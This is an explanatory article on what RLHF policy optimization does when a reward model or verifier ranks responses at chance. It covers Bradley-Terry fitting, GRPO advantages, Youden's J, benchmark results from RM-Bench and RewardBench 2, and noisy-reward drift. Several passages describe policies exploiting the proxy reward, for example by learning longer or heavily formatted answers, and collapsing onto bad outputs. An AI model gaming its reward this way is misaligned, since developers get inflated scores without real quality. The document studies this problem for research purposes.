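# What policy optimization does where the reward model is guessing

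## How a reward model steers training, and what it means for it to guess

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which predicts how good people would find that response. Developers of language models rely on it because people are too slow to score every response themselves. Annotators can compare some tens of thousands of answers, but a training run generates far more. Using a reward model this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Third, a reinforcement learning algorithm samples responses from the language model, scores them with the reward model and adjusts the language model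 towards the responses that scored well. Researchers call the language model being adjusted the policy, because the algorithm treats it as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

Training optimizes the reward model's score, called the proxy reward. The true reward is the quality the score is meant to measure, and the algorithm never compares the two. Suppose a reward model ranks answers about cooking very well but ranks answers about tax law no better than chance. It still scores the tax answers, and the policy changes in response to those scores. How the policy changes depends on how the algorithm turns scores into updates.

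### Fitting scores to preferences

Annotators usually pick the better of two responses to the same prompt instead of scoring each one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) that shares its title with Lambert's book, gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such choices, in which two models were asked who the South African president is. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, adding that political positions can change and suggesting a check of a recent source. The annotator understandably chose the second answer, but it was also much longer and more careful in tone, and the label records only which answer won.

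To turn choices into scores, most reward models use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write d for the score of response A minus the score of response B. Then

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

Say the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 1.5 and the Zuma answer 0.5. From this difference of 1, the formula predicts that a person picks Ramaphosa with probability 73%. A difference of 3 would give 95%, and a difference of 0 gives 50%. The network is fitted by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting it to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. This is equivalent to minimizing the average of −log P over all pairs. At 73%, the loss on this pair is 0.31. If the network had scored the two answers the other way round, P would be 27% and the loss 1.31, and the fitting would push the scores much harder towards the right order.

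The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. Annotators compare answers to the same prompt, so the data don't determine whether an answer that scores 2 on one prompt is better than an answer that scores 1 on another.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a complete training pipeline for reasoning models, describes a reward model built on a 72-billion-parameter language model and trained on 82,000 pairs in a single pass. From one source of 40,000 pairs, the developers removed those that annotators had rated equally good, which left 36,000 pairs and no ties.

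A verifier also scores responses, but it marks each one right or wrong, usually as 1 or 0. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, sorts verifiers by how they work: some compare the final answer with an answer key, some run the response (a program against unit tests, for instance), and some use another language model to judge it. Answer keys and tests don't require human preferences, but they can still lead to errors. A checker that matches strings, for example, may reject "0.5" because the key has "1/2". Verifiers and reward models can also overlap. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the developers trained a reward model on labels from a rule that checked answers. It makes little difference to the training algorithm whether a score comes from a verifier or a reward model.

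### From scores to a changed policy

The algorithms in use belong mostly to the policy-gradient family, and the core of all of them is short. For a prompt x, the algorithm samples G responses from the current policy and scores each one. It works out each response's advantage, which is how much better that response scored than some baseline. Then it changes the policy's parameters a little, so that responses with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less so. In the notation of Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, lightly simplified, the change in the parameters θ is

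Δθ = η · (1/G) · Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

Here η is the step size, Aᵢ is the advantage of response yᵢ, and ∇ log π(yᵢ | x) is the direction of parameter change that makes yᵢ more probable. The reward affects the update only through Aᵢ, so a scoring error changes the policy only if it changes an advantage. The sum runs over sampled responses, so a response that the policy never produces adds nothing, however high its score would have been.

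The baseline is there to cut noise. If every score were positive and the algorithm used raw scores, it would push up every response it happened to sample, good or bad, and the differences would emerge only after a great deal of averaging. Older methods train a second network to predict the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, takes it from the other answers to the same prompt:

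Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

If a verifier accepts one response out of four, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The accepted response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. If it accepts all four, every reward equals the mean and the prompt contributes nothing. In the runs of *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), which used groups of eight, 57% of groups were either all right or all wrong, and the policy could learn little from them under either of the two rewards being compared.

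Because of the division, scores of 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 and 2.0 produce the same advantages as scores of 20, 21, 19 and 20. In both cases the advantages are 0, +1.41, −1.41 and 0, because they depend only on the relative spacing of scores within the group. GRPO also clips its updates, like PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the older algorithm it is based on. Once a step has changed a token's probability by more than a set ratio in the rewarded direction, the push on that token stops.

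Most RLHF recipes add something to hold the policy back. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and the KL penalty charges the policy for its distance from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. Training then maximizes

average score − β · KL(policy ‖ reference)

where a larger β means a shorter leash. This objective has an exact solution. The best policy takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by e raised to the power score/β, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. With β = 0.5, a response that scores one point above another gains on it by a factor of e², about 7.4. If all responses to a prompt score the same, the factors cancel and the best policy is simply the reference model. But if the scores differ for no good reason, the same factor of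 7.4 applies, since the penalty limits the distance the policy can move without regard to why it moves. Practice varies. *DeepSeekMath* set the coefficient at 0.04 and sampled 64 responses per question. *Nemotron-Cascade* set it to zero and sampled eight. According to Lambert, many training runs for reasoning have switched the penalty off entirely.

Best-of-n selection also uses a reward model, but without training anything. The policy writes n responses, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. The effect resembles a small amount of reinforcement learning, but with a strict limit. A response can be selected only if it is among the n samples, so selection can raise its probability by at most a factor of n. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, and Lambert notes in *Over Optimization* that it typically moves the policy much further from the reference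 model, as measured by KL divergence.

### What counts as guessing

Pairwise accuracy is the natural measure for a reward model. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) computes it in the standard way, as the share of unseen pairs in which the reward model scores the better response higher. Chance is 50%, and reward models can fall to about that level. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), models that ranked 97% of familiar pairs correctly ranked only 52 to 56% correctly after a change of domain.

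Verifiers need a slightly different measure, because a verifier that accepts nearly everything will accept nearly every correct answer too. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct responses that it accepts, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of incorrect responses that it accepts. Youden's J, which Youden proposed in 1950 as a measure of how good a test is, is the difference:

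J = TPR − FPR

A perfect verifier has J = 1. *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, a commentary on medical testing, explains that a test gives no information at J = 0 and misleads when J is negative. The table shows this for a prompt on which 300 of the policy's 1,000 responses are correct.

| Verifier | TPR | FPR | J | Correct responses accepted | Incorrect responses accepted | Correct share of accepted |
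|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 90% | 10% | 0.8 | 270 | 70 | 79% |
| Lenient guesser | 90% | 90% | 0 | 270 | 630 | 30% |
| Coin flip | 50% | 50% | 0 | 150 | 350 | 30% |
| Inverted | 40% | 60% | −0.2 | 120 | 420 | 22% |

The lenient guesser looks good if judged only by how many correct answers it recognizes, but 30% of what it accepts is correct, the same share as in the unfiltered pile. Accuracy can also hide the problem. If 900 of the 1,000 responses had been correct, the lenient guesser would have been right in 82% of its verdicts, with J still at zero. True-positive and false-positive rates do not depend on how common correct answers are, so neither does J, which is calculated from them. *From blue November to broader diagnosis* illustrates this property of the two rates for medical tests, using half a million simulated tables.

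Guessing begins at the same point whether we measure J or pairwise accuracy. If the verifier independently judges one correct and one incorrect response, and a coin flip breaks ties, the correct response wins with probability (1 + J)/2, so J = 0 is equivalent to 50% pairwise accuracy.

Rad and colleagues show that under GRPO the expected advantage of a correct response exceeds that of an incorrect one by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Training therefore moves probability towards correct answers when J is positive, though slowly if J is small, and towards wrong ones when J is negative. When J is zero, their model predicts no systematic movement in either direction. This derivation assumes that the verifier's errors depend only on whether the response is correct. Without that assumption, J = 0 still means that correct responses score no better than incorrect ones on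 average, but long responses, say, could score better than short ones.

### Unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses

A guessing region is a set of inputs on which the proxy reward ranks the better response above the worse one no more often than chance. The region can consist of prompts or of responses, and training works very differently in the two cases.

Suppose the reward model cannot judge answers to tax questions at all. The training set fixes how many tax questions the policy receives, and the policy cannot change that, so every pass through the data produces more uninformative scores. Developers who know about the problem can remove the questions. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports that prompts unfamiliar to the reward model often made training unstable or even caused it to collapse. Its developers therefore drew their RLHF prompts from the reward model's own preference data and left out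 mathematics and competitive programming, for which they had verifiers they trusted more. In early experiments, including the mathematics prompts had lowered performance on AIME25, a mathematics competition benchmark, by 2%.

Deleting prompts does not prevent unfamiliar responses. Even on a familiar prompt, the policy may begin to write responses unlike those the reward model was trained on, and how often it does so changes with every update. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) describes this as a built-in weakness of RLHF: as the policy moves away from the reference model, more of its responses fall outside the reward model's training data. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) proves that, under certain local conditions and once overoptimization has set in (the true reward falls while the proxy still rises), the step that raises the expected score also moves the policy towards responses that the reward model scores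 inaccurately. *DeepSeekMath* addressed the problem by retraining the reward model on the policy's recent output, mixed with 10% older data. Verifiers can have the same problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that, without an answer key, rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one, although that measurement comes from outside reinforcement learning.

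Training can also move the policy away from responses where the reward model is guessing. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* had never learned from unfinished reasoning and happened to give unfinished responses low scores, so training steered the policy away from them. Arbitrary high scores would have made such responses more common. This effect is limited to responses, because training doesn't change how often each kind of prompt appears.

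A policy does not always drift toward responses where the reward model is unreliable, and how fast it does so has to be measured. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* logged the true correctness of all 25,600 responses in each run and found that its reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout, with no sign of a growing gap. However, the runs lasted only 100 steps on a model of 1.7 billion parameters, compared with roughly 800 steps for the RLHF stage of *Nemotron-Cascade*, so they provide little evidence about longer training.

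### Three candidate outcomes

Where the reward model is guessing, the policy can drift, exploit the proxy reward, or collapse. It drifts when the scores push in no consistent direction, so its changes depend on which outputs happen to be sampled. In exploitation, the policy learns some feature, such as a longer answer or a confident opening, that raises the proxy reward without changing the true reward. In a collapse, the true reward falls, often to near zero, while the policy settles on a narrow set of bad outputs.

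Rad and colleagues' equations predict drift at J = 0. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports that training the policy on prompts the reward model could not judge reliably sometimes led to collapse. Gupta and Joshi find that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors the policy can learn to trigger cause a stall in true reward or a collapse, sometimes even when such errors are rare at the start. All of these outcomes are compatible with a pairwise accuracy of 50%, so which one occurs must depend on something that accuracy doesn't measure.

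## Where reward models score at chance, and what the same 50% can hide

Reward models that look good overall can still be guessing on some kinds of pairs. RewardBench, which Lambert and colleagues released in 2024, became the standard test for reward models. It has about 3,000 pairs of answers, divided into ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. *S2J* (2025) reports that a language model acting as the judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, picked the better answer in 97.5% of the ordinary chat pairs but 58.3% of the difficult ones, where guessing would get 50%.

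A high score on RewardBench can mislead too. According to *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), current models have nearly saturated it, and in its mathematics pairs only the preferred answers put the final result in a box. A reward model could rank those pairs correctly by format, without checking any mathematics. Testers have to vary correctness and format separately to find out whether it does.

### Crossing correctness with style

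Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, did this for 1,327 prompts in chat, mathematics, code and safety, collecting one correct and one incorrect response to each. On about four prompts in five, GPT-4o wrote both responses, so that the quality of the writing would reveal little about which was correct. The rest were harmful requests, for which GPT-4o wrote the refusal and an uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful answer. For chat, they got GPT-4o to insert factual errors into its own good answers, and human annotators checked that the errors were there. For mathematics and code, they sampled until they had one answer that passed the answer key or unit tests and one that failed. GPT-4o then wrote plainer versions of each response, so that each existed in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. Short correct chat answers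 average 40 tokens, and formatted ones average 423.

Three correct versions against three incorrect ones make nine pairings, which fall into three splits:

| | Incorrect answer is short | Incorrect answer is detailed | Incorrect answer is detailed and formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer is short** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct answer is detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct answer is detailed and formatted** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

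A reward model that rewarded only length and heavy formatting would get 100% on the easy split and 0% on the hard one. On the normal split the styles match, so ranking the responses correctly would require scoring their content.

In 2024 the best of nearly 40 reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on the easy split, 74.7% on the normal split and 46.6% on the hard split. Liu and colleagues compared the hard-split score with the 50% expected from guessing, but that score is the average of four very different domain scores: 34% in chat, 28% in mathematics, 31% in code and 93% in safety. The model wasn't guessing in any of these domains. It was wrong about twice as often as right in the first three, and nearly always right in safety, where one answer refuses and the other complies.

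### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Leading reward models have improved a great deal since then. *Skill-RM* (2026) lists a successor, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, at 92.8% on RM-Bench overall. This score averages the easy, normal and hard splits, so the model must get at least 78% of the hard pairs right even if it gets every easy and normal pair right. Its developers trained it on 26 million curated preference pairs.

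Reward models trained on less carefully curated data still show the old pattern. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, trained one from the language model Gemma 2 9B on a widely used public dataset. It scored 87.6% on the easy split, 70.6% on the normal split and 42.4% on the hard one. When they reweighted the training pairs to counter the style bias, the hard score rose to 56.6% and the easy score fell to 73.6%. The normal score (69.1%) and the overall average barely changed, so the reweighted model relied less on style but was no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

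Many reward models still score poorly on code. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang et al., 2026) compares 16 reward models and judges on RM-Bench by domain. Their code scores range from 47.5% to 66.6%, although several of them exceed 90% on safety. The comparison includes several models from 2024 and omits Skywork-Reward-V2, so it is better evidence about typical reward models than about the best ones.

In most subsets of *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so chance is 25% rather than 50%. The prompts come largely from real conversations that no earlier benchmark had used, and models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. The table gives scores for four of the 21 leading models, in percent.

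| Model | Factuality | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Safety | Focus | Ties | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, as a judge | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 | 79.5 |
| Claude Opus 4, as a judge | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 | 76.5 |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 75.6 | 35.0 | 64.5 | 92.2 | 91.3 | 76.3 | 72.5 |

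The "precise instructions" subset contains requests such as answering without the letter u. For each request, one response obeys and three don't, and a short program can tell which. Yet the lowest score there is 35.0%, from a model that averages 72.5%. If we extend the Bradley–Terry formula to four answers and assume that the good response leads each of the others by the same amount, picking the right one 35% of the time corresponds to ranking 62% of pairs correctly, and 66% corresponds to 86%. The leading models are therefore above chance on this subset, though some not by much. Smaller ones can be at chance. In *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), a judge with four billion parameters got 19 of the 60 instruction-following items right (31.7%). Guessing would get 15 on average, and a difference of four could easily be luck.

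The record overall score on RewardBench 2 has hardly moved. *Skill-RM* reports 85.0% for its own method and 84.1% for Skywork-Reward-V2. These figures can't be compared directly with those in *RM-OPD* (2026), which splits every four-way item into three pairs. That raises chance to 50% and makes its scores look much higher. The Gemma-based model from *Patterning in Practice* scored a respectable 77.4% on RewardBench 2 in the original format, but only 42.4% on hard pairs in RM-Bench.

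A reward model can score at chance because of how the test is worded. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested five leading reward models on ETHICS, a collection of moral judgments. The models averaged 70 to 75% overall, but they scored above 92% on questions about virtue and only 42 to 56% on utilitarian questions, which ask the model to pick the more pleasant of two situations. When the prompt was changed to ask for a pleasant situation, all five models scored between 69 and 79% on the standard version of the utilitarian questions. The models had the relevant knowledge, but the first prompt had not drawn it out. A region where a reward model guesses under one wording may therefore be smaller, or absent, under the wording used in training.

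### Judges on disputed criteria and hard problems

Many developers now score responses with a language model that checks them against a rubric, one criterion at a time. Gupta and Joshi cite accuracies from 55.65% to 84.81% for such judges on difficult criteria. The figures come from *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026). *RubricEval* first had four judges assess each response against its whole rubric, and dropped every criterion on which all four agreed. The judges then reassessed the remaining criteria one at a time, giving written reasons. Items on which they now agreed went into the easy set. For the rest, two further models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, reviewed the reasons, and if those two agreed, their verdict became the correct label in the hard set.

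Accuracy here is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of satisfied criteria that the judge accepts and the share of unsatisfied criteria that it rejects. It equals (1 + J)/2, so 50% again means J = 0. Of the 12 judges tested on the hard set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored lowest at 55.65% (J = 0.11) and o3 scored highest at 84.81% (J = 0.70). GPT-4o scored 84.4% on the easy set and 56.0% on the hard set. On hard items from instructions with explicit constraints, it scored 48.5% (J = −0.03).

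These numbers describe the judges' performance on the hard items, not their general error rates. The selection alone forces low scores, because at least one of the four original judges was wrong on each hard item, which capped their average at 75%. The top score, o3's, is inflated because o3 helped set the labels. People who checked a sample of labels from both sets agreed with 85% of them, so some of the judges' apparent errors may be labeling errors. Still, a policy trained on rubric scores will encounter disputed criteria, on which many judges provide very little information.

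Problem difficulty has a similar effect on judges that work without an answer key. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge one another's solutions to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. They measured difficulty by how often the models solved a problem in 64 attempts each. Judges recognized correct solutions less often as problems got harder. Gupta and Joshi report that one verifier rejected 0.6% of correct answers in the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% in the hardest.

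Zhou and colleagues found no consistent link between a problem's difficulty and how often verifiers accept incorrect answers. Acceptance depended instead on which model wrote the answer, since stronger models make mistakes that are harder to spot. If a verifier rejects only 17% of a strong model's wrong answers, the figure given earlier, its J cannot exceed 0.17 even if it accepts every correct answer. Both weaknesses are present when a strong policy attempts hard problems, which are the problems developers of reasoning models most want to train on.

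### Five reward models with the same accuracy

Reward models with similar accuracy can produce very different policies. *R-Align* (2026) compares two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that scored about equally well on three benchmarks. Reward rose steadily in training with either one, but the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following. Both judges were well above chance. At 50% accuracy there is even more room for differences, because half the rankings are wrong and the accuracy doesn't show which half.

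Suppose we have 100 prompts, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, and five reward models that each rank exactly 50 of the pairs correctly. Training visits every prompt 100 times, and for simplicity, we assume the policy produces the same two answers each time. In a group of two, GRPO gives the higher-scoring answer an advantage of +1 and the other −1, however close the scores are.

Some reward models that score at chance give both answers almost the same score. In an example from RM-Bench, one response correctly says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and another is identical except that it says "entanglement". The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored them 4.48 and 4.47. An algorithm that only subtracts the group's mean would give them advantages of +0.005 and −0.005, and the policy would barely move. GRPO would give them +1 and −1. A third response, which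 repeats the error at greater length, scored 4.66. In a group of all three, GRPO's advantages would be −0.65 for the correct answer, −0.76 for the short incorrect one and +1.41 for the long incorrect one.

A **fresh coin** reward model picks the winner at random every time it is called, and happened to get 50 right when we measured it. Each visit to a prompt pushes the policy fully one way or the other, but the pushes mostly cancel. After 100 visits, the net push is typically around 10, out of a possible 100.

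A reward model with **fixed arbitrary preferences** always prefers the same answer in a given pair, so the pushes on a prompt don't cancel out. Which answer it prefers is in effect an accident of how the network was trained. On 50 prompts the policy receives 100 pushes towards the correct answer, and on the other 50 it receives 100 towards the incorrect one. The preferred answers have no property in common, so what the policy learns on one prompt is of little use on the next.

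**The reward model always prefers the longer answer.** The correct answer is the longer one in half of the pairs. Each prompt again gets 100 pushes in a constant direction, but now all 10,000 pushes favor length. They therefore add up across prompts, and the policy can learn to give longer answers even on prompts it has never seen.

Suppose 50 of the prompts are algebra, where this reward model always ranks the pair correctly, and 50 are geometry, where it always ranks the pair backwards. J is +1 in algebra and −1 in geometry, so it averages to zero, but the policy is consistently trained toward the better answer in algebra and the worse one in geometry.

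The length-based reward model is also right on half of the pairs, but the policy can change the length of its responses, whereas it can't change the subject of the prompt. Gupta and Joshi call an error random only if it depends on nothing about the prompt or response except whether the response is correct. Of these five reward models, only the one that flips a fresh coin each time clearly meets that definition. Scoring each pair only once wouldn't distinguish it from a reward model with fixed arbitrary preferences.

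### Telling them apart

Three tests distinguish the five, and none requires training. The table shows the result each test would give in the idealized case, with accuracies in percent.

| Reward model | Same pair scored ten times | RM-Bench easy / normal / hard | Accuracy by subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-ties | Tiny gap every time | 50 / 50 / 50 | 50 in each |
| Fresh coin | Winner keeps changing | 50 / 50 / 50 | 50 in each |
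| Fixed arbitrary preferences | Same winner, clear gap | 50 / 50 / 50 | About 50 in each |
| Longer answer wins | Same winner, clear gap | 100 / 50 / 0 | Depends on which answers are longer |
| Right on half, wrong on half | Same winner, clear gap | 50 / 50 / 50 | 100 in one, 0 in the other |

Scoring the same pair repeatedly shows whether a judge is flipping a fresh coin each time. Ten coin flips would pick the same winner every time with a probability of 1 in 512, so among 100 pairs we would expect this for none, or perhaps one. The test matters mainly for judges that write out their reasoning before a verdict, because the reasoning can differ between calls. An ordinary reward model is a fixed function and returns the same number for the same text, apart from tiny rounding differences, so repeats add little, and the size of the gap between the two scores identifies near-ties instead.

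That gap is meaningful only relative to the reward model's scale. Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared scores for sentences about occupations that differed only in whether the pronoun was male or female. Averaged over occupations, the gap was 0.002 points for one reward model and 27 for another. They attributed the difference to the second model's unbounded scale. A sensible comparison is the typical gap on pairs the same model ranks well.

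Style-matched pairs expose a preference for length or formatting, particularly when testers add the mismatched pairs from the rest of the RM-Bench grid. Liu and colleagues' full results include two Tulu 2.5 reward models with almost the same average accuracy, one on code and the other on mathematics. The first, trained on votes from the chatbot comparison site Chatbot Arena, averaged 50.0% on code. Its three splits were 83.9%, 50.6% and 15.5%, close to the pattern of a model that judges by style alone. The second averaged 51.4% on mathematics, with splits of 54.4%, 52.1% and 47.7%. Neither style nor correctness had much influence on it. These scores could result from near-ties, noise or fixed arbitrary preferences.

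A preference for style can also reverse between domains. Another Tulu model, trained on the Nectar dataset, got 74.5% of easy and 15.9% of hard pairs right in chat, so richer style raised its scores. In mathematics it got 32.1% of easy and 63.6% of hard pairs right, so plainer answers tended to score higher. Pooling the two domains would make the style effect look much weaker than it is in either one.

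A reward model that is right on half the pairs and wrong on the other half also scores 50%, and scoring smaller subsets separately can reveal this. Ghazaryan and Dönmez give a mild natural example from StereoSet, a test that pairs a stereotypical sentence with one that contradicts the stereotype. A later version of the Skywork 8B reward model from 2024 ranked the contradicting sentence higher in 49% of pairs, which looks neutral. The figure was 57% for race and 60% for religion, but 42% for professions and 36% for gender. RM-Bench has a starker case in its safety prompts, where half the score comes from harmless questions that sound dangerous. On style-matched pairs, a Tulu model trained by a different method on Chatbot Arena votes ranked the better response higher for 94% of the harmless questions but only 30% of the harmful ones, because it usually scored helpful answers above refusals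 in both cases.

Splitting the data can also produce false patterns. If a reward model guesses at random on 100 pairs and we divide them into ten subsets of ten, it will score at least 80% or at most 20% on about one subset by chance. A tester who finds such a subset should therefore collect new pairs of the same kind and check whether the pattern holds.

Fixed arbitrary preferences are the hardest to establish, because every other explanation has to be ruled out first, and the winner may depend on a property of the text that nobody has thought to test. The Ties subset of RewardBench 2 avoids part of this problem by using questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. If a reward model always scores "red" far above "green", a difference in quality can't explain the gap. Malik and colleagues give credit when all correct answers score above all incorrect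 ones, and further credit when the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. The 21 leading models they evaluated scored between 67% and 91%, so such arbitrary preferences may well persist in reward models that are good at most other things.

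## Scores without information: cancelled gradients, drift and magnified noise

Of the five reward models that score at chance, the fresh coin is the easiest to analyze, because its scores don't depend on the responses. On average, the scores don't push the policy in any direction, but individual updates still move it. How far they move it depends on the learning rate, the number of samples in each update and how the algorithm rescales the scores.

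### Why the average update is zero

Suppose a policy answers a prompt with response A 80% of the time and response B 20% of the time. Its only parameter is the logit z, the log-odds of A, which here is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. Raising z makes A more probable. The policy-gradient update uses ∇ log π(y), the rate at which the log-probability of the sampled response y changes with z. This equals 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 for A and −0.8 for B.

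If a coin flip gives the sampled response a reward of 1 or 0, the expected change in z is zero. A reward of 1 for A raises z by 0.2 times the step size, and a reward of 1 for B lowers it by 0.8 times the step size. The fall is four times as large, but the policy samples A four times as often as B, so the two cancel on average: 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.

This works for any number of responses and parameters. If the reward r is independent of the response y, the expected update splits into a product:

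E[r ∇ log π(y)] = E[r] · E[∇ log π(y)]

The second factor is always zero. Since ∇ log π(y) = ∇π(y)/π(y),

E[∇ log π(y)] = Σ π(y) · ∇π(y)/π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇ 1 = 0

If a coin flip sets the reward r independently of the response, the expected policy gradient is zero, because the probabilities of all the responses add up to one whatever the parameters are. This holds whether the coin lands heads 50% or 90% of the time. GRPO computes its advantages from the rewards alone, so if the rewards are independent of the responses, the advantages are too, and the same derivation applies with Aᵢ in place of r.

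The derivation assumes a fresh flip for every response, so it doesn't apply to fixed arbitrary preferences. It also assumes that each update uses samples from the current policy, but PPO and GRPO often take several steps on one batch and clip the later ones. This can leave a small systematic bias in the updates even when the rewards are random.

### Why the policy moves anyway

The gradient is zero when averaged over every response the policy could sample and every result of the coin flip, but a real update uses only one draw of each.

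Suppose a policy gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each, the rewards are randomly +1 or −1, and the learning rate is 0.1. Here ∇ log π(y) is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, so the first update moves z up or down by 0.05, and the probability p of A becomes 0.512 or 0.488. Each later update starts from wherever the last one ended, and nothing pulls the policy back. After n random steps of equal size, the typical distance from the start is the step size times √n, which for 1,000 updates is 0.05 × 31.6 = 1.58. The standard deviation of z is a little lower than this, because the steps shrink on average as p moves away from 0.5, so p typically lies between 0.17 and 0.83. One run may end up preferring A by four to one and another may prefer B by as much, with no evidence for either.

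Real training averages each update over many samples, which slows the drift. Rad and colleagues note that the fluctuations shrink with the square root of the group size. If each update in the example averaged 64 samples instead of using one, the standard deviation after 1,000 updates would be about 0.2, and p would typically stay between 0.45 and 0.55. Most runs also return to a given prompt far fewer than 1,000 times, so drift on any single prompt is usually slow unless the learning rate is high.

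The same arithmetic shows roughly how close to chance a verifier must be to count as guessing. Suppose A is correct, B is incorrect, and the verifier has a small positive J. Each update moves z towards A by 0.05 × J on average, on top of the random 0.05. Over n updates, the systematic part grows in proportion to n and the random part to √n, so the systematic part becomes larger after about 1/J² updates. That takes about 100 updates for J = 0.1 (55% pairwise accuracy) and 10,000 for J = 0.01 (50.5%). In a run much shorter than 10,000 updates, a verifier with 50.5% accuracy has much the same effect as a coin flip.

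### The sign of J

Rad and colleagues turn the average push into an equation for a whole training run. Write w for the share of wrong answers among the policy's answers to a prompt. They derive

dw/dt = −η · (J/σ) · w²(1 − w)²

where η is again the step size and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. J/σ is the gap in expected advantage between correct and incorrect answers. The average push on the logit is this gap times w(1 − w), by the same calculation as in the 80/20 example. The second factor of w(1 − w) converts a change in the logit into a change in probability, which is small when w is near 0 or 1.

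These factors greatly affect how fast the policy improves. When a quarter of correct answers are marked wrong and a quarter of wrong answers are marked correct (J = 0.5), the policy improves about 550 times more slowly on a prompt it answers correctly 1% of the time than on one it answers correctly half the time.

Every other factor is positive, so the sign of J sets the direction of the whole run, as it does for a single update. The share of wrong answers shrinks towards zero if J is positive, grows until every answer is wrong if J is negative, and only drifts if J is zero. Rad and colleagues conclude that, in this model, a noisy verifier with positive J changes how long training takes but not where it ends.

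They estimate that training at J = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as with perfect rewards, but this is exact only when half the answers are wrong. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, show that random errors multiply the expected GRPO update by J times the ratio of the clean to the noisy standard deviation. With 25% errors in both directions (J = 0.5), progress is about three times slower than with clean rewards when 90% of answers are wrong, and nine times slower when only 1% are. Near the end of training, clean rewards are almost all equal, so GRPO divides by a small standard deviation and penalizes the rare mistake heavily. False rejections keep the standard deviation from shrinking, so mistakes no longer get this larger penalty. In Rad and colleagues' equation, the share of wrong answers eventually falls in proportion to 1/t² if the verifier never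 rejects a correct answer, but only 1/t if it sometimes does.

To test the equation, they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter language model, on 10,239 Python problems for 1,410 steps. They sampled eight programs per problem and used no KL penalty. Unit tests determined whether each program was correct, and they then flipped the verdicts at random, response by response. They ran each setting five times and evaluated the policies on 594 other problems. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of these.

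| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

At J = 0 the gain is three or four problems out of 594, so the policy learned little from 1,410 updates on pure noise and showed no harm.

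In the two runs at J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. The early part of Rad and colleagues' equation explains this better than the late-training rates they cite, which actually favor a verifier with no false negatives. When 87% of answers are wrong, a verifier that accepts 70% of the wrong answers and all the correct ones produces rewards with a standard deviation of 0.44. One that accepts no wrong answers and 30% of the correct ones produces a standard deviation of 0.19. Dividing by the smaller number makes the push 2.3 times as strong. On that reasoning, the ranking could reverse once the policy gets most problems right, which never happened in these runs.

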